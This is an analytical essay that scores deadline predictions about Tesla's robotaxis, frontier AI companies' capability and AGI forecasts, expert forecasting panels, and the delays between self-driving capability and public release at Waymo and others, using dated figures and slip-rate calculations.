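In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would launch "unsupervised" self-driving as a paid service in Austin in June. The service opened on time, on 22 June, so measured by date alone this was one of Musk's best self-driving predictions. But it had about a dozen cars, which carried safety monitors, and only invited passengers could ride. People had staked $7.2 million on the prediction site Polymarket over whether the launch would meet a set of written criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that, with hours left, the market odds that it would were close to zero.

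Scope shortfall is easiest to measure when the promise contains a number. In 2020 Tesla delivered 499,550 cars after Musk had said it should comfortably exceed 500,000. Hudson Labs marks that as a "no", as it does the million robotaxis promised for that year. The shortfall was 0.09% for the deliveries and 100% for the robotaxis, so a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a total failure.

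In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla's robotaxi service would probably reach half of the US population by the end of the year, and in October he said that the Austin area alone would have 500 or more cars by then. By New Year the robotaxis with safety monitors covered part of Austin. Even counting everyone in the metropolitan area, that is less than 1% of Americans, which is more than 98% short of the target. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, found 59 cars in the entire Texas fleet on 9 June 2026, 88% below the 500 promised for Austin and more than five months after the deadline.

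A shortfall can often be restated as a delay. Tesla had about 420 robotaxis in Texas in early September and permission to run 811 without drivers by 21 October. Texas as a whole therefore passed 500 at least eight months late, and Austin, which has only part of the fleet, can't have got there sooner. Both descriptions are correct, but "88% short" makes the June fleet sound hopeless, whereas "eight months or more late" suggests a company that was behind and catching up. An analyst who has the data should give both.

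It is not always obvious how to measure a shortfall. In September 2025 Musk said there should be no safety driver by the end of the year. Tesla gave its first rides without one on 22 January 2026, so the promise looks three weeks late. But that month a Tesla enthusiast reported taking 58 robotaxis before getting one with no safety monitor, and in June a Bloomberg reporter still found monitors in three of ten rides. If the promise was about the whole Austin fleet, it was nearly eight months late. The right measure would be the share of rides without a monitor, which Tesla did not publish.

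Cybercab production is a similar case. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would begin making the car, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in April. Production did begin that month, at a very slow rate. Musk had included that slow start in his forecast, so it seems fair to count the date as met.

### Tesla in December 2026

The robotaxi service grew quickly in the second half of 2026. The figures for driverless miles come from Tesla's own announcements.

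| Date | Total miles without a monitor in the car |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million |
| 30 September 2026 | Nearly 2 million |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million, possibly including other miles |

The July total comes from *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), and the early September total comes from *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). If all the December miles belong in the table, the total doubled about every four weeks from July.

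Tesla called the 10 million miles "autonomous" but didn't say whether they included supervised driving, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The reported distances suggest that few of the miles were supervised. The fleet had passed 3.3 million driverless miles by about 21 October. Its best week until then was 558,000 miles, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. By early December it was covering about 230,000 miles a day, or 1.6 million a week, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). If the weekly distance rose evenly between those dates, the fleet added between six and seven million miles, about what it needed to reach 10 million.

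Tesla had registered 1,958 driverless vehicles in Texas by 4 December, 1,224 of them Cybercabs. Registration permits a car to carry passengers but doesn't show that it is in service. Kothari writes that Robotaxi Tracker, an outside project that relies partly on reports from the public, put the working fleet at more than 1,300. Both figures are more than twenty times the June count of 59, but the larger is about 0.2% of the million cars that Musk promised for 2020.

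With less than four weeks left in 2026, Tesla was well short of its year-end targets. The eight areas where it ran cars without monitors totaled about 1,620 square miles. Austin accounted for 689 of those after an expansion that week, though enthusiasts found they could not get a ride in every part of the zone.

| Promise for the end of 2026 | When Musk made it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
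| "Dozens of major cities" | January 2026 | 8, a third of the 24 that "dozens" requires |
| A quarter of the US, by land | January 2026 | Less than 0.05% |
| A quarter of the US, by people | January 2026 | At most 16%, counting everyone in Texas and Florida |
| A quarter of the US, by states | January 2026 | 2 states, or 4% |
| A dozen states | April 2026 | 2 |
| "Millions" of fully autonomous Teslas | April 2025 | About 2,000 registered in Texas |

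The January target was missed whatever unit "a quarter" refers to. Huang (2026), in *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check*, noticed that Musk took a more cautious tone about robotaxis after the second-quarter results. A trend chart doesn't show a change in tone until someone also changes a date.

Regulators could still slow the service down. By October the US road-safety agency had sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards. Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

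In July 2025, Musk expected customers to be able to use unsupervised self-driving in their own cars in some areas by the end of that year. On 21 October 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 instead. The target had slipped 18 months over 15 months, a rate of 1.2 months per month, and the milestone had shrunk as well. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that owners would be adding their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages, and the cars would drive themselves only where the robotaxis already operate.

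Musk then brought part of this forward. He said on 16 November that selected Model Y owners might be able to add their cars to the Austin fleet the next month, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi要“众包”了？* (玩车小舟, 2026). If that is the same milestone as Elluswamy's, the date moved six months earlier in 26 days, a slip rate of about −7. It probably isn't, since a trial with chosen owners in one city is much smaller than a general release. But in July 2025 Musk had also said "confidently" that people would be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026, without saying how many or where, so he will have met that date if even a few owners in Austin can do so by 31 December.

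## The record of frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models have a shorter record of predictions than Tesla, and most of their deadlines haven't passed yet. Their record is also easy to cherry-pick, because people repeat a failed prediction about superintelligence for years but hardly anyone remembers a model that came out on schedule.

The table below therefore selects statements by a fixed rule. Each statement comes from the company itself, its chief executive or one of its founders, and gives a deadline or a probability for what AI will be able to do or when a model will come out. Hedged statements are included. If a speaker has dated the same milestone several times, the table lists only the oldest of those statements discussed in this section.

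Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk runs Tesla and the AI company xAI.

| Said | Speaker | Milestone | Condition or hedge | Deadline | By 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2011 | Legg | "Proto-AGI" with basic sight, hearing, movement and language | "I expect" | Dec 2019 | Missed |
| Dec 2011 | Legg | Human-level AGI | No disaster such as nuclear war | About 2027 (implied median) | Open |
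| Jul 2023 | OpenAI | Solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | A human-level AI alignment researcher | Jul 2027 | Open, but the team is gone |
| Apr 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any one person | "My guess" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Apr 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than all people combined | "Probably" | Apr 2029 | Open |
| Jan 2025 | Zuckerberg | AI that works like a mid-level engineer | "Probably" | End of 2025 | Can't be scored |
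| Jan 2025 | Altman | First AI agents "join the workforce" | "May" | End of 2025 | Can't be scored |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | AI better than people at almost everything | "Relatively confident" | Jan 2028 | Open |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | "We expect" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | "I think" | Sep 2025 | Missed |
| Mar 2025 | Amodei | AI writes essentially all code | "May" | Mar 2026 | Can't be scored |
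| Apr 2025 | Altman | Release of the models o3 and o4-mini | "Probably" | Mid-Apr 2025 | Met |
| Jun 2025 | Altman | Systems that find novel insights | "Likely" | End of 2026 | Met |
| Jun 2025 | Altman | Robots that do real-world tasks | "May" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Aug 2025 | Musk | Release of xAI's Grok 5 | None | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Research intern | "Goal" | Sep 2026 | Met loosely, not shown strictly |
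| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | "Goal" | Mar 2028 | Open |
| Dec 2025 | Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 50% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | AI does most or all of software engineering | "Might" | Jan 2027 | Open |
| 2026 | Clark | AI able to build its own successor | 60%+ | End of 2028 | Open |
| 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 50%, with one or two breakthroughs | 2030 | Open |

These 21 statements are a sample, and the two release dates are its least systematic part because companies announce dozens of releases a year. Eleven statements are open, and three are too vague or too hedged to score. For the other seven, the reasons behind the grades are more useful than the count.

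### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the statement about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He was talking about jobs, and he said that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

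He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, which is the natural reading, he was far off. After the six months ended, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

On a more charitable reading, Amodei meant only code at Anthropic, and he later defended the claim on roughly those terms. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt checked the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He counted merged code, which engineers have accepted into a shared codebase, and estimated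 that Claude wrote about 50% of it across the company. Only a minority of teams were at 90%. Including single-use scripts would have brought the total closer to 90%, but few listeners would have thought Amodei was counting those.

So the prediction failed on both readings, but Claude's share of the code later rose. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the 90% figure that the company's leaders had been quoting included scripts and experimental code, and some of the merged lines Claude didn't write came from other automatic tools rather than people. If, for example, Claude wrote 82% of all merged lines and those tools wrote 9%, Claude would have written about 90% of the lines not written by those tools.

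Other companies were further behind, and surveys gave even lower figures. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* tracks the AI-generated share of Google's new code since 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* gives Microsoft's figure. DX (2026), a company that measures developers' productivity, surveyed developers at more than 500 organisations, and Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

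| When | Whose code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google, new code | 25% |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% |
| Autumn 2025 | Google, new code | 50% |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, merged code | About 50% |
| Early 2026 | DX survey, merged code | About 30% |
| April 2026 | Google, new code | 75% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, merged code | More than 80% |
| 2026 | JetBrains survey, new code | 47% |

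These figures measure different things, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) is right that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. But no broad survey comes near 90%, 21 months after Amodei spoke. Anthropic reached the milestone perhaps eight months or more after the deadline. If May 2026 counts as the arrival date, the wait was 14 months instead of six, a duration ratio of 2.3. Greenblatt had guessed 9 to 15 months.

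The milestone also meant less than it seemed to. Greenblatt thought that even a true 90% would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. METR (2026) adds that AI code can be wordier than human code for the same function, and that researchers may generate some of it for fun. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

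At Davos in January 2026, Amodei went further and said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do from end to end (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). That includes the design and judgement he had left to programmers a year earlier.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

The two texts that Anthropic published for the US government in March 2025 give slightly different dates. In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The formal submission (Anthropic, 2025) gives "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which allows about nine more months.

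Both texts describe a system with the same four properties. It matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and it can use any interface that a person uses for digital work. It can reason on its own through tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It can control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

Anthropic has published most about the third property. It said in its June 2026 essay that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%. Anthropic also said that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals for itself. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September the company put the share of its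 AI research and development that Claude leads at about a quarter. A system equal to Nobel laureates would presumably lead a larger share, at least in the field its makers know best.

Anthropic therefore looks likely to miss its forecast of early 2027, though a model not yet seen outside the company could change that. In October 2025 Greenblatt worried that Anthropic would admit a miss late instead of revising its date during 2026. The June essay neither repeats nor withdraws the date. It says that if the trend holds, AI could handle tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks, which is one of the four properties in the forecast.

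Amodei's own forecast that month was less definite than the company's wording. At the think tank, he gave a "maybe 70 or 80 percent" chance of Nobel-level models within two, three or "maybe four years", so by March 2029. If we take 75% by that date and assume the same chance in every month, the probability by March 2027 was 50%, so a miss in 2027 would not be very surprising. The 50% also matches Greenblatt's reading of "we expect".

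### Altman's three years

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) lists agents in 2025, novel insights in 2026 and robots in 2027. Only the last two are predictions, though people often quote all three that way. The essay came out in June 2025 and says that 2025 "has seen" the arrival of agents that do real cognitive work. The forecast about agents dates from January, when Altman wrote that the first ones "may" join the workforce that year. Some companies did use coding agents in earnest by December, but because Altman wrote "may", the forecast would have been just as true if none had.

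The essay calls systems that can figure out novel insights "likely" in 2026. By almost any interpretation this came true, since AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems that year. AI agents also ran research projects. In April, Anthropic had a group of them work on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

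The forecast was easy to meet if read loosely, though. In May 2025, a month before the essay, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than the best method known since 1969. Mowshowitz noted the ambiguity at the time in *Thanks For the Memos*, calling the sequence bold, depending on the meaning of "may" and on what counted as a novel insight or a real-world task.

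Altman's prediction about robots is also hard to grade. Factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades, so a grader has to guess what he meant. He may have meant humanoids that do useful work. In September 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought no deployed humanoid was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

### Four years to solve alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike explained the plan in an interview, AXRP's *24* (2023). The team would first build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest. OpenAI stated up front the condition its timeline depended on, which most companies don't do.

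OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. A half-dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both leaders left. By then, the promised amount would have been a small share of the company's computing power, because it was based on the July 2023 level and the total had kept growing.

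The target technically stays open until July 2027, but the plan failed in 2024 because it lacked the people and resources it needed. The old deadline also conflicts with OpenAI's newer dates. Its automated AI researcher is now due in March 2028, eight months after the deadline for the problem that such a researcher was supposed to help solve. Someone tracking only the final milestone would have to wait four years to learn that the plan had failed, although the missing computing power was already evidence of this in the first year.

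### Musk, Legg and Hassabis on AGI

Musk has dated the same broad milestone at least five times since 2024.

| Said | What AI will be | By |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one person | About the end of 2025 |
| December 2025 | AGI | 2026 |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any person | End of 2026, and "no later than next year" |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
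| September 2026 | Better than people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

The first date comes from Fortune (2024) and the second from Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. The third comes from NDTV (2026) and the fourth from Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026). The last comes from Jin's Russian news report, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026).

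Between April 2024 and August 2026, the deadline slipped 24 months in just under 29 months, a slip rate of 0.83. That is within the range of his self-driving dates. The comparison is rough because the August version excludes anything that involves "shaping atoms" but requires superhuman performance at every digital task. His other AI date has a slip rate of 1.0, because he predicted in April 2024 that AI would surpass all of humanity combined in five years, and in January 2026 his estimate was still five years.

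In September 2026 Musk also tied AGI to a product instead of a date. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he said Grok 5 would be AGI, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Grok 5 was already overdue, since he had promised it for 2025.

Legg's dates have hardly moved by comparison. In December 2011 he gave human-level AGI a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail into the future, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. If the curve starts when he wrote, those two numbers imply a median around 2027 and a probability of only about 2% by the end of 2018. Fourteen years later, he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

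However, the apparent stability depends partly on how AGI is defined. The 2025 forecast is for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. If the 2011 forecast meant minimal AGI, the median slipped by about one year in fourteen. If it meant full AGI, the median slipped by four to seven years, a slip rate of 0.3 to 0.5, which is still lower than Musk's.

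Legg did worse on a nearer and more specific milestone. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all mostly learned rather than programmed. No single system combined these by then. DeepMind's Gato came out in 2022 and could caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

According to The AI Corner's summary of his view, Hassabis puts the odds of AGI by 2030 at 50% and thinks it will probably take one or two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The 50% presumably covers both making the breakthroughs and building AGI from them in time. His bar for AGI is high because he wants a system that is consistently good, while today's systems are brilliant at some things and poor at others. No single outcome can show a 50% forecast to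 be plainly wrong, so the steadiness of Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts is some evidence of how often they change their minds but very little evidence yet of their accuracy.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Outside forecasters have often erred in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated how AI would score by mid-2025 on several benchmarks, including MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). They also estimated when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared their forecasts with what happened.

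| What AI achieved by July 2025 | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| The QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. Forecasters with excellent general records had put the odds against this at more than 40 to 1. Experts in the field did better, but they also underestimated the speed of progress. One unexpectedly fast stretch of progress could produce all four misses in the table, so they don't count as separate failures.

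Biosecurity experts made a similar mistake. Most had said AI wouldn't cross a critical capability threshold until 2030, but the institute reported in July 2025 that AI had crossed it early that year.

Trends based on older data can also underestimate the pace of progress. Anthropic's June essay gives a task length of about an hour and a half for its best model of early 2025. A year at METR's seven-month doubling time would have raised that to about five hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve, which fits a doubling time of four months.

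Forecasting Research Institute staff recall that Nate Silver, the election forecaster, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In spring 2025, professional forecasters beat a team of bots on Metaculus by about 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals' lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

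Clean cases of companies underestimating their own progress are harder to find, because their leaders rarely publish cautious dates. Altman's recollection of his own expectations is weak evidence. In a September 2026 interview, he said that a year earlier he had not expected a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but fifteen months before the interview, Altman (2025) had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He may have forgotten how confident he was, or he may have meant a longer period by "close" than by "short-term". Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is better evidence, since METR found that it understated how much the company's research had sped up.

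Adjusting forecasts after each disappointment has also been unreliable. In one informal chart of forecasters' published AGI dates, nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, but all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round, which asked about AGI. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, two decades after most company dates.

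Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave 80%. Without that assumption the dates are later. For the experts, the 25% point of 2039 becomes a 20% chance, and 2050 becomes 40%. The 50% point moves to about 2057. (This treats the group's medians as one person's beliefs, so it's only approximate.)

The milestones differ as well as the dates.

| Forecaster | 50% date, or the nearest thing to it | What the system must do | Must it be on sale? |
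|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2027 | Match Nobel winners in most disciplines | No |
| Musk | End of 2027 | Beat people at anything digital | Not stated |
| Legg | 2028 | Do the cognitive tasks most people do | No |
| Hassabis | 2030 | Perform consistently across all cognition | No |
| Panel experts | 2050, if this century | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, on 90% of tasks | Yes, at no more than five times a person's cost |

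The panel's standard is lower than Anthropic's in one respect, since matching a 90th-percentile accountant is easier than matching a Nobel laureate. Otherwise it is mostly stricter. AI would fail the panel's standard if it lagged in a single job, whereas Anthropic's covers only most disciplines. The panel also requires a commercial product at a limited price.

The question asks when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives. Forecasting Research Institute researchers revised an earlier report after critics pointed out that they had confused a forecast of what panelists would say with a forecast of what would happen.

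These differences could account for several years of the gap but can't plausibly account for twenty, so most of the gap is real disagreement about the pace of progress. Greenblatt's forecast falls between the two camps. In October 2025, he thought there was about a 50% chance that the leading AI company would have fully automated its research engineering by early 2032.

The panel's near-term record is a reason to doubt its late dates. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours long. The experts predicted that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress predicted for eight months had come in under three weeks.

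The experts' median forecast for an eight-hour task at the same success rate was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which is less than six months at a doubling time of four months and less than ten at seven. Even the slower trend therefore reaches eight hours in early 2027. But a panel can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about AGI, if the last few jobs take much longer to automate than one would expect from benchmark scores.

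### How scorecards grade these forecasts

A scorecard's result can depend on its grading rules as much as on the forecasts. AGIRecord, a site that lists AGI predictions, marks Legg's 2011 forecast as incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI. The site uses 2018 as his predicted arrival date because he had included that year in the early tail of his distribution. This confuses an unlikely early date with the forecast itself. In the numbers he published that December, Legg gave about a 98% chance that 2018 would pass without human-level AI, and his median date has only just arrived.

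Yes-or-no grades also don't show how near a miss was, as with Tesla's deliveries. Six months after Amodei made his coding prediction, an ITPro headline described it as nowhere near reality. That was fair for the industry as a whole, but eight months later Claude was writing more than four fifths of Anthropic's merged code, which suggests that Amodei wasn't badly wrong about the direction. It makes more sense to grade separately whether a prediction met its date and how late the milestone came, if it came.

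People who grade AI companies' predictions often have a stake in the result. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) correctly points out that Musk moved his date from 2025 to 2027 without saying so. Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI companies who had offered Musk a million-dollar bet against both dates. In the same post, he judges that AI has solved approximately none of ten challenges he helped to set. His bet makes his position clear and gives him a reason to be careful, but someone with no stake should grade the challenges.

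Greenblatt had a stake as well, since he had expected Amodei to be wrong about the code. His grading is still the most useful, because he wrote down what he counted, excluded things like synthetic training data, and said what would change the verdict. He also scored the disagreement in *bits*. A forecaster wins by one bit if he gave the actual outcome twice the probability his opponent did. Greenblatt read Amodei as 65% confident of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. He reckoned that he had won by a little over one bit, so he must have put the chance of failure slightly above 70%. Scoring this way penalizes overconfidence but still gives some credit to forecasts that miss.

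Repeated predictions of the same milestone are also best counted once, under an early date. Counting Musk's five dates separately would give him five misses for what is really one belief if they all failed. It would also reward someone who says "next year" every year, because they will eventually be right. If AGI arrived in 2027, a scorecard could credit Musk with three hits for the last three dates in his table, even though his earlier dates had been uninformative.

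### What hit rates the record supports

| Type of milestone | Scored | Met on time |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow capability | 3 | 1, or 2 on the loose reading of the research intern |
| Product release | 2 | 1 |
| AGI-type | 2 | 0 |

These counts are too small to use as rates. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0% to 84% with no successes in two tries, and from about 1% to 99% with one. Even these intervals assume that the cases are independent and were not hand-picked, and neither assumption is quite true. Changing one verdict, such as the one on the intern, moves the rate for narrow capabilities from a third to two thirds.

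The record supports only weaker conclusions. For narrow capabilities, it is reasonable to start by assuming that about half will arrive on time, with a fair chance that the rest will arrive within two or three times the promised period, as the 90% figure did at Anthropic. The sample gives no reason to use a different estimate for product releases, although a date two weeks away deserves more trust than one at the end of the year. No leader has yet met a deadline for an AGI-type prediction. One of the two misses was by Musk, who sets dates too early for nearly everything, and the other was a side prediction from 2011, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's chances or Hassabis's.

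The sample of AGI-type forecasts that can be checked will grow quickly, because many of the open dates fall close together. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI comes due first, in early 2027, followed by Musk's latest date at the end of that year and Amodei's outer limit in January 2028. Legg's 50% date and Clark's 60% forecast both run to the end of 2028. If AI again progresses faster than expected, several of these forecasts could come true together. That would be closer to one piece of evidence about the pace of AI than to separate proof of each forecaster's good judgement.

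## The delay between a capability and its release

Most open forecasts about AGI concern what a system will be able to do. People who hope to use the system or worry about its effects also need to know when the company will release it, which can be years after the capability exists. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone on public roads in Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel. Google's project became Waymo, which did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

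After a first success, the developer still has to make the system fail rarely enough, get any permits it needs, build enough copies and decide to release it, so the release date remains uncertain. Making failures rare enough can take longest when failures kill people. If a car drives N miles without a certain kind of accident, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of such accidents is below about 3/N per mile. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo's whole Californian fleet drove 33 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace the test would take almost two years.

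By early 2020 Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads in eleven years. It therefore had to judge safety from simulation and from minor accidents, which are much more common than serious ones. A company that makes a chatbot can run a million test conversations overnight, and most of the failures it misses will only result in a user getting a bad answer.

### Self-driving cars

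Between 2016 and 2018, several companies besides Tesla gave dates for self-driving cars.

| Company | Said | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | July 2016 | A fully autonomous car in production by 2021 | Its 2021 flagship, the iX, had driver assistance only |
| Ford | August 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel, in high volume, in 2021 | Postponed to 2022, then dropped when its partner Argo AI closed that October |
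| Lyft | September 2016 | Most of its rides in autonomous cars within five years | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in part of San Francisco from June 2022 |
| Waymo | Late 2017 and 2018 | A driverless service open to the public in 2018 | Opened in December 2018 with safety drivers, and without them in October 2020 |

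None of the five companies kept its date. Waymo was 21 months late. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was about 30 months late if a small night-time service counts, although General Motors had promised one "at scale". The other three gave up, so an average delay would leave them out. These are well-known promises rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such promises fail.

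A release can also be temporary, as Cruise's was. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended its permits, Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors ended the robotaxi programme after spending more than $10 billion. A forecasting question only about whether Cruise would launch by the end of 2022 would have resolved "yes", but that answer would have been little help to anyone planning to rely on the service in 2025.

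Waymo's history is long enough to separate the causes of delay.

| What took the time | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, Phoenix | First ride with nobody else in the car, October 2015 (in Austin) | Driverless service open to the public, October 2020 | 60 |
| Permit, San Francisco | Application to charge for driverless rides, December 2022 | Approval, August 2023 | 8 |
| Opening up, San Francisco | Approval, August 2023 | No waiting list, June 2024 | 10 |
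| Fleet growth, all cities | Public service in Phoenix, October 2020 | About 4,000 cars, October 2026 | 72 |

Permits explain little of the first five years. In January 2018, Arizona allowed Waymo to run a ride service, 33 months before the company opened driverless rides to everyone there. The pandemic took up some of 2020, but for most of the wait Waymo didn't yet have cars it trusted without a driver. The permit mattered more in California, because Waymo's employees had been riding around San Francisco without a driver since March 2022. Even there, Waymo spent longer admitting people from its waiting list than waiting for the regulator. The last row overlaps with the two above it, so the months can't be summed.

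Waymo moved faster in later cities. It named Denver as a future market in September 2025, and Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it began opening rides there a year later, as well as in San Diego and Tampa. San Diego opened about two weeks after California's regulator approved it, so the permit may well have been the last thing Waymo needed there.

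The service was large by then, though much smaller than Waymo had once planned. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives a figure of more than half a million paid rides a week in October 2026. Bloomberg's estimates by city, reproduced by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, place more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, over half the fleet. According to Stumpf, Waymo reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To meet the first target, it had to double its fleet in ten weeks, after taking more than seventeen years to reach its existing size. In March 2018, Waymo had said that Jaguar would build it up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, so by about 2022. If that counts as the same milestone, the target date has moved back five years over a period of 8.6 years, a slip rate of about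 0.6.

Waymo's growth has also slowed. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, a doubling time of under five months. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026. If cars elsewhere were as busy, the national total would be a little over 600,000, and the doubling time since April 2025 would be more than a year. Waymo had hoped for a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

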